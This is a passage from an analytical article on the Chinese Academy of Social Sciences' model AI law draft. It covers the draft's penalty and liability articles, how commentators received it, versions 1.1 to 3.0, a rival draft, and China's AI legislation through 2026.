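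The evidence of copying is stronger for Article 64. Apart from the names of the companies and authorities, its wording is nearly identical to Article 33 of the 2022 algorithm rules. It even keeps a penalty that suspends "information updates", which suits a news feed but makes little sense for AI that reads scans. The drafters changed the cross-reference in the second paragraph, which the English translation omits, but the new one is wrong. It cites Article 42, on developers of listed AI, for the formalities of closing a service, which are in Article 49. The number may have been correct in an earlier draft.

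Lawmakers could fix all these errors in an afternoon. Left in place, they would give companies an easy argument against a fine.

### Compensation and leniency

When AI harms someone's personal rights and the developer or provider has failed to meet its duties under the law, Article 66 requires the company to pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault. If Heron's system misread a scan and a patient was harmed, Heron would have to show that it had acted properly. This helps the patient, who has no access to Heron's logs or test results.

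This helps the patient less than the PIPL would, since the PIPL makes a company liable for harm unless it disproves fault. Article 66 also requires that the company failed to meet its legal duties, so the patient might first have to prove that Heron had broken a rule. The court would base compensation on the patient's loss or Heron's gain, or on the circumstances if it could not establish either.

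Article 67 allows prosecutors, consumer organizations and bodies chosen by the Office to sue in the public interest when a provider's violation harms many people. The PIPL has nearly the same rule. Article 67 covers the illegal *provision* of AI, so it does not clearly apply to a company that only develops it.

Under Article 69, a company could avoid many of the penalties if an evaluation found its compliance program effective. Its violation would then count as minor, and it would receive no administrative punishment. In criminal cases, prosecutors could decline to approve an arrest, drop the prosecution or recommend a lighter sentence. The article does not specify who would do the evaluation or whether a program set up after the violation would count. It also does not exclude serious or repeated violations, so a company facing a fine of 50 million yuan could avoid the whole fine.

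## How the draft was received and what became of it

### Early coverage

Independent Chinese reaction from August and September 2023 is hard to find. Beijing Normal University's notice lists the chapters, mentions the negative list and calls the draft a "Chinese-style governance approach", but contains no quotes or criticism. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported "significant interest" in version 1.0 from the AI sector at home and abroad, but named no commenters.

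Wang Jun's argument that clear duties would help business was not independent either, because she helped write the draft. Johanna Costigan quotes her in the DigiChina commentaries without naming her employer, so it is unclear whether Wang worked for a news outlet that covered the draft.

Foreign reactions are better documented. Trivium China called the text a "hypothetical draft" and took it as a sign that debate over the official law was well underway. FA Magazine's *China’s AI Law Will Focus On Industry Applications*, an article for financial advisers, predicted that many of the draft's core elements would enter the final law and that the National People's Congress would receive an official bill before the end of the year.

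FA Magazine relied on the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) as a precedent, tracing most of its basic principles to earlier work by scholars. Graham Webster of DigiChina drew nearly the opposite lesson from it, because so little of the scholars' 2005 text survived. The forecast was wrong at least about the date, since the AI law was still pending in the State Council's plan for 2024.

FA Magazine discussed what the draft would have meant for foreign investors. A permit holder would have needed a Chinese citizen in charge, and the magazine suggested that this would let the authorities arrest that person without a diplomatic dispute. It also expected the article on retaliation against foreign restrictions to matter most for chips and cross-border data. Makers of chatbots such as ChatGPT would have lost less, because China already barred their products.

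### The later versions

The most detailed criticism came from the DigiChina commentaries of August 2023. The CASS scholars and their collaborators then published three more versions, so readers can compare the objections with the later changes. A change that matches an objection may not be a response to it, since the scholars had planned to revise the text anyway.

| Version | Released | Reported additions |
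|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7 September 2023 | Unclear |
| 2.0 | 16 April 2024 | Ethics expert committee, duties for state bodies and platforms, tax benefits, open-source and intellectual property rules |
| 3.0 | 29 March 2025 | Liability protection for generative AI, help for smaller companies, whistleblower protection, end-user rights |

Version 1.1 came out 23 days after version 1.0. Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes it as covering safety, the division of responsibilities and legal liability, all of which version 1.0 also covered. Akin Gump does not mention whether the scholars corrected the wrong article numbers in version 1.0's penalty chapter.

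CASS and the Internet Society of China gave version 2.0 a bigger launch, at a conference they hosted with Tsinghua, Tongji, Shanghai Jiao Tong and other universities. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), the drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation. They planned English, French and Spanish translations, partly to learn from other countries' experience. Foreign interest also continued, and less than a week later, Ding (2024), in *Expert Draft AI Law Changelog*, pointed readers of his newsletter on Chinese AI to a comparison of versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0.

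Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* reports that the scholars released version 3.0 at a forum organized by a branch of the China Law Society. A multilingual edition followed in June 2025. Zhou and colleagues describe a "safe harbor" for generative AI in version 3.0. A safe harbor normally protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. They present it as a way to balance innovation and accountability when it is uncertain what caused the harm. In such cases, version 1.0 had instead required a company that failed in its duties to prove that it was not at fault.

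Wang and colleagues describe the move from 1.0 to 2.0 as a turn toward incentives for innovation. One example is a tax benefit for companies that invest in AI safety measures, which would make compliance cheaper without relaxing the rules. Most additions in version 3.0 continue in that direction. Whistleblower protection is a useful exception, since a company's staff are often the first to know that it has skipped a safety test.

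### What would be on the negative list?

Two of the DigiChina commentators, Jason Zhou and Mingli Shi, thought the draft's success would depend on what regulators put on the list. Shi warned that a long, broad or vague list could hold back the technology, which the scholars had chosen this approach to avoid. She added that the draft lacked "details or criteria" on the question.

This criticism is slightly unfair, because Article 23 does set general criteria. But a company could not tell from them whether its product would be listed. Its only real protection is the six months' notice of the first list under Article 73.

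Jason Zhou noted that the draft does not explain how the list relates to the ethics reviews run by the Ministry of Science and Technology. The draft leaves open whether a favorable review would help a company get its permit or whether the National AI Office would examine the same questions again.

A company could develop a product on the list if it obtained a permit, so Costigan went too far in describing the list as naming AI firms and services that are "off-limits". Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, correctly noted that the draft has no list of prohibited applications.

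The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI. Jason Zhou saw some resemblance between the Act and the CASS draft because both regulate according to risk, but they differ in who decides what is risky. The engineer Cheng Ying told Global Times in March 2024 that the European law covers high-risk AI in eight areas of application. The CASS draft leaves the whole list to a regulator, which makes it easier to update but makes it harder for businesses to plan.

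Later versions kept the list. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) reports that version 2.0 clearly separates permits for listed AI from registration for everything else, to avoid excessive compliance burdens. Version 1.0 already had that separation, so this was at most a clarification. Version 3.0 proposes assessing whether new and existing rules still suit the technology, which could help prevent an outdated list from staying in force. The drafters' summaries of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) and of version 3.0 describe the list as the basis of the licensing system but give no examples of what belongs on it, so the drafters seem to have still left that decision, the hardest one, to the government.

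### One more regulator

Shi and Qiheng Chen both doubted that a National AI Office would end the rivalry between regulators. Shi said the new body would succeed only if it had concrete powers to investigate, make rules and enforce them, and if lawmakers limited the authority of existing agencies with an interest in AI. She pointed to privacy, where the PIPL had not ended the split between agencies.

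The draft does fairly well on the first condition but largely fails the second, because Article 12 leaves other departments' responsibilities where they were.

Chen explained that this would be hard to fix because existing agencies already deal with problems that AI can cause, such as unfair competition and privacy violations, and others supervise the industries that use AI. Before setting the new agency's jurisdiction, lawmakers would need to know which harms are new and not covered by existing law. If a bank's AI rejects loan applicants unfairly, for example, a financial regulator may already have the expertise and power to act. An AI office would have a stronger case for handling problems that affect several industries, such as a fault in a foundation model that banks and hospitals both use.

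Dorwart also wondered how the Cyberspace Administration and the new National Data Bureau would divide enforcement. FA Magazine had likened the proposed AI office to that bureau, which the government had set up earlier in 2023 under its main economic planning agency. China was evidently willing to create new agencies for digital matters, but each one added to the number of agencies the next would have to negotiate with.

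Version 2.0 added an expert committee to advise on AI ethics, and version 3.0 stressed that supervisory bodies should have technical skill. Both ideas might improve the regulator's decisions, but neither takes power away from another ministry, which was the harder part of Shi's objection.

### Overlap with data protection law

Dorwart thought companies could meet many of the new duties by extending what they already did under data protection law. They could add information about AI to their privacy policies, combine impact assessments, and keep training logs alongside their records of data processing. He was more worried about the division of liability, because the PIPL and the draft sort companies into different roles.

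Suppose Heron, the invented maker of the scan reader, analyzes scans for a hospital that decides how the patient data is used. Because Heron only processes the data on the hospital's behalf, it is an "entrusted" party under the PIPL, and the hospital bears most of the responsibility. Under the CASS draft, Heron is the provider and has most of the duties, while the hospital is a user. Their contract would have to fit both arrangements, and after a single failure they could dispute which law's division of blame takes priority.

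Dorwart also expected overlapping filings and security assessments. He noted that the PIPL already had rules on automated decisions that harm individuals, but to his knowledge nobody had enforced them. This is a good reason for caution about the draft's similar right to an explanation, which would not help a rejected loan applicant if it also went unenforced.

Version 2.0 included provisions on training data and on personal information used in research and development, according to Global Times. These could give developers clearer instructions while they build a model, but the problem with contracts that Dorwart raised mostly arises later, when a company supplies the finished product. The new duties for platform operators may even have increased the overlap with the PIPL, which has its own duties for large platforms.

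### Open-source models

Chen's main criticism was that version 1.0 did not treat open-source models differently. Researchers who release such models may not have the money or staff to meet continuing legal duties. He also thought open-source models were important for spreading knowledge and putting competitive pressure on dominant companies, which usually keep their best models private.

The text supports his criticism. Article 16 encourages open-source platforms and communities, but a researcher who put a small model online for free would still have a provider's duties, and might reasonably decide not to release it.

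The later versions changed most visibly on open source. Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI strategy institute, told Global Times that version 2.0 proposed open-source communities and related guidelines for companies. According to its drafters, version 3.0 includes open-source incentives and adds tax incentives and third-party evaluation for small and medium-sized companies. The scholars clearly came to think the law should address open source, though an incentive differs from an exemption. A tax break is of little use to a researcher who earns nothing from a model, and these descriptions don't make clear how far the revisions cut the filings and audits that concerned Chen.

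### Present harms or frontier risks

In the forum, Chen welcomed the division of duties between developers and providers, and Costigan thought the draft was better than what she called the United States' "zero-regulation approach". The responses overall were not mainly hostile, and the most interesting disagreement was among people who liked the draft.

Costigan liked the draft because she thought it dealt with AI as a product already in use. She contrasted it with two open letters that Western technology leaders had signed that year, one calling for a pause in AI development and the other warning about extreme risks. In her view, such letters distracted from known problems.

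Concordia AI valued the draft partly as evidence that Chinese experts worried about dangers from the most advanced AI models. It pointed to the extra duties for foundation models, the requirement that people be able to take over from listed AI, the reporting of safety incidents to the government, and state support for research on monitoring and safety assessment. Concordia AI's Jason Zhou saw "a degree of convergence" between expert views in China and abroad.

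Concordia AI is right about human control. The idea was already respectable in China, so the scholars took little political risk by including it. In May 2023 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had warned about losing control of advanced AI, and in July the country's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

There is less evidence of a wider concern with frontier risks. Concordia AI itself thought the required safety assessments probably focused on more familiar problems. No article requires a developer to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or evade its operators, and the criteria for the negative list do not mention dangerous abilities. Costigan's reading fits most of the 73 articles, though a few important ones fit Concordia AI's.

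### How influential were the authors?

In DigiChina's forum, Webster presented the draft as an early sign of how "some influential policy thinkers" were approaching the AI law, and Chen also called its authors influential. Concordia AI, however, said in a footnote that CASS was not generally seen as a key actor in AI policy. Both views could be right if CASS had standing in law and policy generally but little record on AI. Zhou Hui, for example, could be a respected authority on internet law without having influence over the officials who would write an AI bill.

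By April 2024 the project's drafters included government advisers, which probably improved its access to officials. Advisers can suggest ideas to officials but cannot make them adopt any, and other groups had similar connections.

### A rival draft

On 16 March 2024, scholars from seven universities and research institutions released a competing proposal. One of its leaders was Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. Her group dropped the negative list and let companies develop AI without a permit. Stricter duties would apply only to "critical AI", such as systems with a major effect on infrastructure or individual rights. If critical AI caused harm, its developer would have to disprove fault, while for ordinary AI the injured person would have to prove it. The group proposed a mechanism for coordinating existing regulators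 instead of a single powerful one. The draft would also allow the use of copyrighted material to train models in most cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Foreign companies would face no obligations beyond existing investment rules, in contrast to the CASS permit system.

### China's AI law by 2026

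*Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) treated the two proposals as a guide to the likely priorities of a future national law. For a while that law seemed to be getting closer. The State Council kept it on its plan for 2024, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress added projects on the "healthy development" of AI to its own plan, for preparatory work. In August 2024 the science ministry confirmed that the AI law was on the State Council's agenda. Akin Gump expected the government to submit a bill that year, but the government did not publish one.

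Wang and colleagues thought the plans were deliberately vague, out of caution, to leave room to adapt as the technology changed. The government could wait because it already had other ways to regulate AI. Jason Zhou had pointed out in 2023 that the algorithm registry and the security reviews for some generative AI gave regulators considerable power. China still had no general AI law, but companies had registered 117 large models with the Cyberspace Administration by March 2024, and the agency proposed rules for labeling AI-generated content that September.

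The legislature then took a smaller step. In October 2025 its spokesperson announced a plan to amend the Cybersecurity Law to include AI provisions, as MLex's *China's top legislature plans AI safety framework in overhaul of Cybersecurity Law* (2025) reported. The resulting Article 20 requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. It sets no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Its general commitments are closer to the CASS draft's support chapter than to the draft's permits and fines.

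Some legal scholars still wanted further AI legislation. In December 2025, Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser and vice president of Zhang Linghan's university, called for progress on it in a Legal Daily article, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). The National People's Congress included AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500 reported after the 2026 plan came out that there was still no official draft.
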